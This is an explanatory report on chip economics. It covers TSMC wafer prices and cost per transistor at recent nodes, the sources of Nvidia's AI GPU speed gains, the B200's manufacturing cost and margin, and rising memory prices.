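Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. An estimate for logic gates alone shows more improvement than one for a whole chip, because SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking. TSMC's densest SRAM cell covered 0.027 square micrometers at 7 nm and 0.021 at 5 nm. At 3 nm, TSMC's N3B process shrank the cell by only 5 percent, and its N3E process went back to the 5 nm cell size because of poor yields.

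Patel and Ahmad calculated how N3E changed the cost per transistor. An N3E wafer cost about 35 percent more than an N5 wafer. Logic density could rise by up to 56 percent, which would cut the cost per logic transistor by about 14 percent. They called this the weakest improvement of any major process in more than fifty years. But on a typical chip, with half its area in logic, 30 percent in SRAM and 20 percent in analog circuits, density rose only about 1.3-fold, so the cost per transistor stayed flat or rose slightly.

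The problem gets worse with each shrink, because the parts that don't shrink take up a growing share of the die. If logic becomes 1.6 times as dense, as TSMC states for N3E, while SRAM density stays the same and analog density rises 10 percent, logic falls from 50 to 39 percent of the chip's area and SRAM grows from 30 to 38 percent. The next improvement in logic density then applies to a smaller part of the die. Designers therefore make SRAM and analog circuits on separate dies with an older, cheaper process and join them to the logic in one package. Packaging adds its own cost, so this saves money mainly on large chips.

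The effect of design costs depends on how many chips the company sells. Rieger cites estimates of $100 to $300 million to design a large 10 nm chip. Design costs had been rising by 35 to 50 percent per generation while the number of transistors doubled, so the cost of designing each transistor fell. For N2, Tom's Hardware relays an estimate of $725 million, which it thinks covers a whole family of chips. That adds $725 to each chip if the company sells one million, but $7.25 if it sells 100 million phone processors. For comparison, an A18 Pro contains about $27 of silicon. An estimate that includes design costs can therefore show costs rising for a small company and falling for Apple at the same node. In CSET's model, design adds $108 and packaging and testing add $80 to the $238 of silicon in each 5 nm chip, according to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*.

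The price of a wafer includes the foundry's profit, so it can rise even when the technology stays the same. It also depends on who bears the risk of faulty dies. TSMC normally charges for the whole wafer, including the faulty dies, but may compensate the customer if the yield falls 10 to 15 percent short of its target. Apple reportedly pays only for working dies. A company with a large die and no such agreement pays more per usable transistor than Apple does at the same node.

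These differences explain why sceptics disagree about when transistors stopped getting cheaper. Or-Bach and Shah say this happened at 28 nm, and Patel and Ahmad say it happened at 3 nm. Bajarin thinks costs flattened well before 3 nm but began to rise clearly only with N2.

### N2 and A16

TSMC's N2 process entered production in late 2025. Jones pointed out that if a 3 nm wafer cost less than $20,000, the rumored N2 price of $30,000 would mean paying over 50 percent more for 15 percent more density. A 50 percent price increase would raise the cost per transistor by 30 percent (1.5 ÷ 1.15), or by 25 percent for a design made up entirely of logic, where density rises by 20 percent. Jones doubted that customers would accept that price and expected TSMC to charge less.

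TrendForce's sources also put an N2 wafer at about $30,000, but they put a 3 nm wafer at $25,000 to $27,000, which makes N2 only 10 to 20 percent more expensive. The cost per transistor would then barely change. The dispute about N2 is therefore mainly about what customers pay for 3 nm. Both 3 nm prices might be correct, the lower for Apple or for an early year and the higher for smaller customers after several price rises, but nobody has published the contracts that would settle it.

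A16 uses the same kind of transistor as N2 but receives power from the back. TSMC first builds the transistors on the front, then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, grinds the silicon down to a few micrometers thick, and adds power wires on the exposed side. Large AI chips benefit most because they draw so much current that ordinary wiring wastes a noticeable part of the voltage, and moving the power wires leaves more room for signals on the front. The extra steps probably explain the rumored $45,000 wafer price.

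TSMC states that, compared with N2P (the improved version of N2), A16 is 8 to 10 percent faster at the same power or uses 15 to 20 percent less power at the same speed, and that its chips are up to 1.10 times as dense. The next table combines these figures with the reported wafer prices, assuming that an N2P wafer costs the same as an N2 wafer and that yields stay equal. The last column divides the cost per transistor by the gain in speed.

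| Step | Wafer price | Chip density | Speed at the same power | Cost per transistor | Cost per unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2P, from $20,000 to $30,000 | +50% | +15% | +18% | +30% | +11% |
| N3E to N2P, from $26,000 to $30,000 | +15% | +15% | +18% | 0% | −15% |
| N2P to A16, from $30,000 to $45,000 | +50% | +10% | +10% | +36% | +24% |

If the higher prices are right, a buyer of A16 silicon pays more per unit of computing as well as per transistor. In return, the buyer gets lower power and more speed from a die that cannot grow much larger. Silicon is a small part of the price of an AI chip, so its maker can accept the higher price more easily than the maker of a cheap phone can.

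TSMC's figures deserve some caution. Besides the gap at N5, the company first announced a 20 percent gain in SRAM density for its 3 nm process and delivered about 5 percent. Jones found that a graph in TSMC's 2024 presentation of N2 showed a 55 percent gain in power efficiency over 3 nm, although the company had announced a 30 percent power reduction. The graph did not appear in the final paper. SRAM density has improved somewhat at N2, where TSMC reports about 38 megabits per square millimeter, but that is less than a fifth above the roughly 32 that Patel and Ahmad calculated for N5, two nodes earlier.

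Bajarin's 2026 model of a large AI die made in one piece goes further than any of these calculations. In it, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and about $11 at A16. Because the model depends on estimates of wafer price, yield and density, Bajarin considers anything from the high single digits to the low teens plausible for A16. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures.

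The N5 figure is close to the $4.80 calculated above for a 600 mm² die. For A16, a rough check uses wafer prices of $16,000 at N5 and $45,000 at A16, a 2.8-fold rise. Density on a typical chip increases about 1.3-fold from N5 to N3E, 1.15-fold to N2P and 1.10-fold to A16, or 1.64-fold in total. The cost per transistor therefore rises about 1.7-fold, which takes the N5 figure to roughly $9 before any loss of yield. Bajarin's $11 also requires somewhat lower yields, which is possible for a new and complicated process. The check uses a rumored A16 price that may also have shaped the model, so it shows that the estimate is consistent with the rumors but does not confirm it. If A16 wafers cost $36,000 instead, the same calculation gives about $7.40, still more than at N5.

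The next process, A14, goes into production in 2028. TSMC expects its logic density to be more than 20 percent higher than N2's, and expects it to run up to 15 percent faster or use up to 30 percent less power. Even for pure logic, transistors will be cheaper than at N2 only if an A14 wafer costs at most about 20 percent more than an N2 wafer.

### Price rises at existing nodes

Until recently a chip designer who stayed on an old process could expect its wafers to get cheaper as the foundry paid off its equipment. At the advanced nodes prices are now going up. TrendForce (2025) reported expected increases of 3 to 10 percent for 2026. Reports about 2027 differ:

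| Reported | Expected rise in 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Up to 10% on advanced and mature nodes | TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* |
| September 2026 | 3 to 6%, with larger rises at 2 and 3 nm | NOWnews' *iPhone明年恐又漲？* (2026) |
| October 2026 | 5 to 10% on advanced nodes, up to 25% for capacity beyond the original allocation | Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* |
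| November 2026 | 10 to more than 20% at TSMC and other foundries | TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) |

The November figure is a poor guide to the price of AI chips because it comes from notices to Taiwanese chip designers, many of whom use older processes, and TrendForce expects the steepest price rises for small 200 mm wafers. TSMC told reporters in September that it does not comment on prices and that its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic" (translated).

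If wafer prices rose 3 to 10 percent in 2026 and another 5 to 10 percent in 2027, a wafer would cost 8 to 21 percent more after two years. An existing chip that stays on the same process gets no more transistors per wafer, so the cost of each transistor rises by the same percentage unless the yield improves. Scarce capacity explains much of the increase. Demand for AI chips has filled the advanced factories, which lets TSMC charge more for wafers whose manufacturing cost may have hardly changed.

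## 2012 to 2026: AI chips that became faster and dearer

Computing for AI became much cheaper after 2012, although the cost of a transistor fell slowly and may have stopped falling around 2020. Most of the gain came from chip design. Nvidia, whose GPUs do most of the world's AI work, redesigned them around the multiplications that neural networks need and sold the faster chips at higher prices.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributed a thousandfold gain in chip speed to four sources at a conference of chip designers in August 2023. His slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), run from the K20X of 2012, which did 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100 of 2022, which did 4,000 trillion. Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the account to the B200 of 2024, which does 20,000 trillion.

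| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do many multiplications | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies counted as one chip | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Merritt also credits the move from 28 nm to 5 nm with a factor of only 2.5 in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's write-up of the 2023 talk. "Huang's law" is a nickname for the rapid progress of GPUs, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

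### Shorter numbers and larger instructions

The K20X used 32 bits for each number in its AI arithmetic, because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. Researchers then found that neural networks produce nearly the same results with much less precise numbers, which take fewer bits. Nvidia's chips moved to 16 bits, then to 8 and, with the B200, to 4.

Short numbers save so much because the circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper, so the work grows with the square of the length. Dally's slides give the energy and area of single operations on a 45 nm process. The table shows the totals for one multiplication plus one addition, the basic step of a neural network. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

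| Format | Energy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, with fractional parts | 4.6 pJ | 11,900 µm² |
| 16-bit, with fractional parts | 1.5 pJ | 3,000 µm² |
| 8-bit whole numbers, added to a 32-bit total | 0.3 pJ | 420 µm² |

The 8-bit step uses a fifteenth of the energy of the 32-bit step and less than a twentieth of the area. All three rows describe the same manufacturing process, so a designer can get this gain without making transistors smaller.

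The second-largest source was a cut in overhead. Before a GPU can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which costs about 30 pJ. Dally compared three kinds of instruction for 16-bit numbers:

1. An instruction that does one multiplication and one addition spends 1.5 pJ on arithmetic. With the overhead, the step costs 31.5 pJ.
2. An instruction that does four multiplications at once, which Nvidia added in about 2015, spends 6 pJ on arithmetic. Each step costs (6 + 30) ÷ 4 = 9 pJ.
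3. An instruction that multiplies two tables of four by four numbers, added in 2017, does 64 multiplications and spends 110 pJ on them. Each step costs (110 + 30) ÷ 64 = 2.2 pJ.

That is a 14-fold saving, close to Dally's factor of 12.5. Nvidia calls the circuits that run the third kind of instruction tensor cores.

The factor of 2 for skipping zeros is less certain. Many of the numbers in a trained network are close to zero, and a programmer can often set them to zero without harm. Since 2020, Nvidia's data center chips have been able to skip two out of every four neighboring numbers if those two are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as work done, so a network without these zeros runs at half the advertised speed.

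The last factor comes from using more silicon. A printing machine can expose only about 850 square millimeters at once, and Nvidia's largest dies had reached that size, so the company joined two such dies in one package and sold them as one GPU. In a Singapore lecture transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said of this step that "we kind of cheated a little bit." Two dies do twice the work of one but need twice the silicon and about twice the power, so the buyer gets more speed per GPU but no more per dollar of silicon. By Dally's figures, speed rose about 5,000-fold from the K20X to the B200 and speed per watt rose 1,250-fold, so power use per GPU rose about fourfold.

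### How much the smaller transistors supplied

Dally measured the manufacturing process's contribution by the improvement in speed per watt. From 28 nm to 4 nm, the energy saving was about threefold and the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, although the node names imply a sevenfold gain.

This way of counting leaves out density. Between 28 nm and 5 nm, the number of transistors on a graphics die of the same size rose about tenfold. A chip limited by power can't run ten times the transistors at full speed, so speed per watt is a reasonable measure of what the process alone would have given. But at 28 nm, the thousands of extra multipliers in an H100 would have needed several dies, so part of the gain that Dally credits to design depended on smaller transistors.

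An independent estimate gives a similar figure for later nodes. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, asks how much faster AI programs would run if a designer rebuilt a 12 nm chip at 3 nm on a die of the same size, about 800 square millimeters. It divides a program's running time into a share spent on arithmetic, a share spent waiting for memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrives from the memory chips) and a share lost to other delays. The speedup is

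speedup = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ a + bandwidth share ÷ b + delay share ÷ d)

where a, b and d are the speedups of the three parts. For a language model the shares are 64, 26 and 10 percent. The 3 nm chip has room for 6.7 times the arithmetic circuits, and each runs 2.165 times as fast, so a is 14.5. Memory bandwidth does not depend on the node, so b is 1. If delays improve with the square root of the extra area, d is 2.6. The sum is then 0.044 + 0.26 + 0.039 = 0.343, and the speedup is 2.9. Three full nodes of traditional scaling would have given 8. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the result only to about 3.3, because the program would still wait for memory.

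The 2.9 is a best case because it assumes that all of the computing area shrinks as much as logic does, but on-chip memory has barely shrunk since 5 nm. In tests on two Nvidia chips, the method was usually slightly too optimistic. It predicted that the A100 would run a language model 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, the V100, but the measured figure was 2.1. For a program that recommends products, it predicted 1.8 and the measured figure was 1.2.

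### The trend across 102 Nvidia chips

Dally's account follows one line of flagship chips. The trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues found rest on 102 Nvidia data center GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. For each property they fitted the curve

value = α × e^(β × year)

which gives a doubling time of ln(2) ÷ β. They used the makers' peak speeds without the bonus for skipping zeros. For chips older than 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, they used the 32-bit speed instead. They fitted the trends once for all the chips and once for only the fastest chip of each year.

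| Property | Doubling time, all chips | Growth per year, all chips | Growth per year, fastest chip of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 62% | 69% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3 to 3.4 years | about 23% | about 30% |
| Release price | 5.03 years | 15% | 23% |
| Power | 15 years | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 2.0 years | 41% | about 37% |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 1.6 years | 55% | 55% |

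For 32-bit arithmetic, speed grew by 51 percent a year across all chips and speed per dollar by 31 percent. The 37 percent in the last column is the growth in speed divided by the growth in price.

The fastest chips gained speed more quickly than the full sample, but their speed per dollar grew more slowly because their prices rose faster. Each tenfold gain in speed came with a price about 2.5 times as high among the fastest chips and about 1.9 times as high across the full sample. At the fastest chips' rates, ten years of progress gives 187 times the speed at 7.7 times the price, or 24 times the speed per dollar, compared with about 32 times across the full sample.

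The power figure for the full sample doesn't represent the chips in large AI clusters well. Roughly 60 chips in the sample draw between 200 and 300 watts, because a card in a standard computer slot can draw only about 300. The fastest chips don't use that slot, and their power rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

The price trend is also less certain than the speed trend. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for these chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102 chips. The year of release explains only about half of the variation in price across the full sample, but 97 percent of it among each year's best chips. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real increase was somewhat smaller.

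Studies that include other kinds of GPU find a different split. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, earlier analyzed about 170 devices from several makers, many of them for desktop computers. Its figures, quoted by Del Sozzo and colleagues, show 32-bit speed growing by 28 percent a year and speed per dollar by 30 percent, so the price of a device hardly changed. Nvidia's data center chips improved by almost the same amount per dollar, 31 percent, but their speed grew by 51 percent and their price by 15 percent. The two studies differ much more on 16-bit arithmetic, where Epoch AI found a gain of 30 percent a year per dollar and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 41. One reason is that Epoch AI analyzed tensor cores separately from ordinary circuits, while Del Sozzo and colleagues pooled the two because they compete for space on the same die.

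### What mixed number formats do to the thousandfold figure

At a trade show in 2024, Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight years. He compared the P100 of 2016, with 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, to the B200, with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, including skipped zeros. That works out to 138 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison switches from 16-bit to 4-bit operations. For 16-bit arithmetic, they find growth of 73 percent a year, even when they count skipped zeros.

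Speed usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves, so the change from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of four. Skipping zeros accounts for another factor of two. Without these two changes, the gain is 132-fold, or 84 percent a year.

Dally's figure has the same problem. The H100's 4,000 trillion operations are on 8-bit numbers with zeros skipped, while the K20X worked on 32-bit numbers.

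| How the H100's speed is counted | Gain over the K20X | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, zeros skipped | 1,000 | 100% |
| 16-bit, no skipping | about 250 | 74% |
| 32-bit, no skipping | about 125 | 62% |

The last row is based on the assumption that the H100 runs at half its 16-bit speed on 32-bit numbers. Progress in that row is still fast, and most of it comes from tensor cores.

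The table also shows that Dally's breakdown depends on how the gains are attributed. Dally credits shorter formats with a factor of 16, based on the energy a multiplication takes. On the H100, going from 32 to 8 bits raises the speed only about fourfold. This is probably partly because a chip must also move numbers around, and the energy for that grows with the number of bits rather than its square.

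Buyers did get the extra speed, since they now train and run large models mostly on short numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout, which keeps the unit constant but understates the speed modern training gets from a chip. Mixing number formats in one trend is most misleading in a forecast, because extending the trend assumes that numbers will keep getting shorter at the same rate.

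### One pair of chips: the P100 and the GB300

Epoch AI compared the P100 with the GB300, a version of Nvidia's leading chip of 2025. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch. It is about 200 times as fast by Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number to compare chips across number formats.

| | GB300 relative to P100 | Growth per year over nine years |
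|---|---|---|
| Price in 2025 dollars | 5.5 | 21% |
| Speed | 200 | 80% |
| Speed per dollar | about 37 | 49% |

A budget that bought 55 P100s in 2016 could, adjusted for inflation, buy ten GB300s in 2025. Those ten do as much computing as 2,000 P100s, about 37 times as much as the 55 could do. All of this gain came from speed, because the price per chip rose. If the price had stayed the same, a dollar would have bought 200 times as much computing. Part of the price increase pays for the second die and more memory, and part goes to Nvidia's profit.

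The figure of 200 appears to be based on 4-bit arithmetic. The B300, a close relative of the GB300, does about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which comes to 56,000 trillion when multiplied by the number of bits. The same product for 16-bit numbers is only 36,000 trillion, because Nvidia designed this generation to be especially fast at 4 bits. The P100's product is about 304 trillion. At 16 bits, the newer chip is therefore about 118 times as fast, and a dollar buys about 21 times as much computing. A 118-fold increase over nine years is growth of 70 percent a year, almost the same as Del Sozzo and colleagues' 69 percent for the fastest chips.

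Like the mainframe makers of the 1950s and 1960s, Nvidia sold customers more speed at a higher price. A buyer who needs only the speed of one P100 gains much less, because the leading chip now costs 5.5 times as much. Such a buyer benefits only by renting part of a chip or sharing one. Nvidia's chips allow this because they can be divided into several smaller virtual processors.

### Memory falls behind

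A chip reaches its peak speed only if memory supplies numbers fast enough. In 2007 the C870 could do 4.5 operations for every byte it read from its memory chips. The newest chips in Del Sozzo and colleagues' sample can do about 300. A program must therefore do far more operations on each number it fetches to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

Nvidia narrowed the gap between memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed somewhat in 2016, when it adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Its P100 read 732 gigabytes a second, while the best chip of the previous design read 333. Since then arithmetic speed has grown faster than bandwidth. At the trend rates for all chips, speed grows 127-fold in ten years and bandwidth only about eightfold. Memory bandwidth per dollar improved by only about 8 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about a decade.

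The lag matters most when a language model writes an answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. With a single user, the chip uses each weight for only one multiplication per reading. In the *NUS120* lecture, Dally contrasted this with reading a prompt, where the chip handles many tokens at once and is limited by the speed of its arithmetic. Operators can serve many users with each reading of the weights, but each user then waits longer.

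Shorter numbers also ease the memory limit, because the same bandwidth carries four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. They have been the only source of speed that eased the limits on both memory and arithmetic.

### Which gains can be repeated

Shorter number formats were the largest source of speed, but they can add little more. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Nvidia already needs special methods to make 4 bits accurate enough. Most of the numbers in a network lie near zero, so Nvidia's 4-bit format cuts off the rare large values and uses its 16 possible values for the range where most numbers lie. Every 16 numbers also share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. According to Dally, choosing the range well makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. He favors logarithmic numbers, which would cut the worst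 rounding error of a 4-bit number from 13 to 9 percent, a much smaller gain than another halving.

Larger instructions can save little more energy. Overhead once used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic and now uses about 11 percent as much, so eliminating it would save about a tenth of the two combined.

Nvidia also made room for AI arithmetic by removing circuits that AI doesn't need, such as those for 64-bit numbers. 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has few of these circuits left to remove.

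Skipping zeros could go further, because some networks work as well with more than half their connections removed. But the zeros then fall in irregular places, and the hardware is fast only when numbers arrive in a regular order. Makers can also put more dies in a package, as long as buyers accept the extra silicon and power.

Smaller transistors remain a repeatable source of gains. At Dally's rate of a factor of 3 in twelve years, they add about 10 percent a year, doubling speed per watt every seven or eight years. By TSMC's figures, the step from N3E to N2P does somewhat better, with a 36 percent power saving that allows 1.56 times the arithmetic per watt.

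Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because using fewer bits per number and putting several dies in one package may soon bring diminishing returns. Dally, whose company sells the chips, was more confident in 2024, when he expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data.

Nvidia's research group has built a small test chip that does 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100. Both are made on a 5 nm process. The comparison favours the test chip, because it worked on 4-bit numbers, half of them zero, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. The test chip was most efficient at its lowest voltage, 0.46 volts. Its clock ranges from 152 megahertz to 1,760 megahertz at full voltage. If the best efficiency comes at the slowest clock,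 a product built this way would need more than eleven times the silicon to match the speed of the same design at full voltage, so it would use less electricity but cost more to make.

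## 2023 to 2026: what buyers pay for AI computing, and who keeps the gain

Nvidia's B200, its leading AI chip of 2024, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. With a gap that wide, the price need not closely follow the manufacturing cost. The cost figure comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The dies that hold the transistors make up only about a seventh of that cost.

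### What a B200 costs to make

| Part | Estimated cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (192 gigabytes of HBM) | $2,900 | $14 to $17 per gigabyte |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, spread over 4.5 to 5 million chips |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 | 65 to 95 percent of packages work |
| Two logic dies | $900 | $17,000 per wafer, 40 to 70 percent of dies work |
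| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and tests | about $500 | The remainder |

Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range, then repeatedly drew a random value from each range and added up the cost. The logic dies are the easiest part to check. For each die to cost $450, a $17,000 wafer must supply about 38 working dies. At a yield of 60 percent, the wafer must hold about 63 dies of 800 square millimeters.

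The packaging losses are the least certain part, with a range of $420 to $1,700. When a package fails its test, Nvidia cannot recover the dies and memory inside it. A loss of $1,000 on parts worth $3,800 means about 79 percent of packages work. Most of the lost value is memory, so memory accounts for about $3,700 of the total once losses are included.

The estimate leaves out research, software, networking equipment and the rest of the server. It also relies on guesses about unpublished contracts. TSMC does not disclose how much each customer pays for packaging, so Epoch AI started from Nvidia's share of packaging capacity and allowed Nvidia's share of packaging revenue to be up to 1.3 times as large.

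The gross margin on a B200 is 79 percent at a price of $30,000 and 84 percent at $40,000. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was about 73 percent. Nvidia sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, and probably earns a lower margin on the other equipment. Research spending takes up a small part of the gross margin. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

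### Passing on the cost of wafers and memory

Suppose a B200 sells for $35,000 and the price of a wafer rises by half, from $17,000 to $25,500. The two logic dies then cost $450 more, or about $570 more including dies lost in packaging. The table compares this with a doubling of memory prices.

| Change | Added cost per chip | Price rise if Nvidia adds only the extra cost | Price rise if Nvidia keeps the same percentage margin |
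|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price up 50 percent | $570 | 1.6% | 9% |
| Memory price doubles | $3,700 | 10.5% | 57% |

If Nvidia raises its price only by the added cost of the wafer, a much more expensive wafer hardly affects the buyer. AI chip designers can therefore afford to outbid other customers for wafers. The four largest US designers could get more wafers this way, since they used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

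The last column shows a much larger effect, because a seller with a margin of about 82 percent charges roughly $5.50 for every dollar of cost. Nvidia seems to aim for a percentage margin. It reported a company-wide margin of 72.4 percent in mid-2025 and 75.0 percent in mid-2026, and it plans for 72 to 73 percent in its next financial year. If Nvidia keeps to that range, any increase in its costs will eventually raise prices by a much larger amount.

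Memory is also becoming a larger part of the cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent, while logic dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

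The shares are uncertain. If only the cost of memory is wrong, the early share is between 48 and 56 percent and the later one between 60 and 67 percent. If all the costs are wrong in the least favorable directions, the ranges widen to 42 to 62 percent and 54 to 73 percent, and they overlap. The share very likely still rose, because designers put more memory on each chip, from 141 gigabytes on an H200 to 288 on a B300.

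### Performance per dollar of the chips that buyers chose

Trends in price-performance usually count each chip model once, however many customers bought it. In 2026 Epoch AI published a measure that weights the models by sales. For each quarter since 2023,

performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chips. Speed is again peak operations per second times bits per number, and prices are in 2025 dollars. The next table shows the average for five of the quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for individual chips and scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

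| Quarter | Share of spending on Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

A line fitted through all twelve quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year, with a range of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Price cuts on existing chips contributed little. The H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

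The 49 percent figure is a weak basis for a forecast. The series contains one large change of chip generation, and performance per dollar rose by only about 2 percent in the last quarter, when most buyers had already switched. Calculating growth from only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year.

The GB300's score of 2.33 also appears to count 4-bit speed, as its 200-fold lead over the P100 did. At 16 bits the score would be about 1.4 to 1.5, below the older GB200's 1.76. The average for the last quarter of 2025 would then be about 1.85, and the series would have grown about 29 percent a year from its first point to its last.

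### Google's chip and the size of the margin

Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip that Google designed for its own data centers, has the best score in the series. By the end of 2025 it delivered 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Most of that advantage comes from how Epoch AI priced the two chips. Google did not sell the TPU v6e, so Epoch AI used what Google paid its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin.

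A chip sold at an 80 percent margin is priced at five times its cost. As a rough correction, if Google sold the TPU v6e at that margin, its score would drop from 5.88 to about 1.2, between the H100 and the GB200. If Nvidia sold the GB200 at cost, its score would rise from 1.76 to about 8.8. The comparison slightly favors Nvidia because Google's cost includes its partners' profit, but it gives little evidence that the TPU is cheaper to make for its speed.

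Spending on chips that companies design for themselves therefore raises the average without any progress in engineering. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 5 percent of spending and 11 percent of performance. Google's and Amazon's customers do not automatically get that saving, because their rental prices include a margin that Epoch AI did not count.

Competition could also lower Nvidia's prices in a single step. At an 80 percent margin, a chip that costs Nvidia $6,400 sells for $32,000, and at 50 percent it sells for $12,800. That drop would multiply performance per dollar by 2.5, equal to 2.3 years of growth at 49 percent a year. It could happen only once, and a chart of past prices would not show when. In November 2026, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to compete with its customers' own chips. Colette Kress, then interim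 chief executive, did not answer directly.

### Why AI buyers pay for speed

PC and phone makers wanted cheaper chips, while AI is "rewarding performance at a premium," according to TechInsights' *AI Is Driving the Semiconductor Industry Toward a $2 Trillion Market*. Bell's distinction between application-limited and cost-limited buyers explains much of this difference. A phone has to be fast enough for its owner, who earns nothing from extra speed. A company that runs AI models sells the output of its chips and currently has more demand than it can serve.

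Rental prices suggest that owners gain more from a faster chip than from a cheaper one. In September 2026 a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean report on data from the trading platform Ornn. At that rate, a chip rented all year brings in about $59,000. If its $35,000 price were halved, the owner would save $17,500 once. If the chip were twice as fast at the same price and its rent doubled too, the owner would earn another $59,000 every year. These sums ignore electricity, servers and idle hours, and rents would fall if every chip became twice as fast, but the gap is large enough that it would remain after large corrections.

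Scarce electricity strengthens the preference. An operator with a fixed supply of power can grow only by getting more work from each watt, because it has no power to run additional chips, however cheap they are. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a rack of Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, earns 39 percent more revenue and 42 percent more profit per gigawatt than the best GB300 system.

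Nvidia charges for that advantage. Jensen Huang estimates that Nvidia's revenue from each gigawatt of data center rises 60 percent, from $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with Rubin (finanzen.at, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia's Next-Gen Vera Rubin Chips Will Generate $40 Billion*, 2026). If both estimates hold, the operator's yearly revenue per dollar of Nvidia equipment falls by about 13 percent, even as profit per gigawatt rises. That drop would be a drawback for an operator short of money, but one short of power would still buy Rubin.

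### Memory makers raise their prices

In 2026 the largest new gains went to the companies that make memory. Gartner (2026) forecasts that memory revenue will rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, while revenue from all other chips rises from $589 billion to $718 billion. Memory would account for 83 percent of the industry's revenue growth, mostly because of higher prices.

The price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory on AI chips, rose later than the price of ordinary memory because makers sell HBM on yearly contracts. Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had the stronger position, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Ordinary memory then became so expensive that by early 2026 a wafer of it brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM,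 according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). Makers use the same factories for both, so they could demand much higher prices for HBM in the 2027 contracts.

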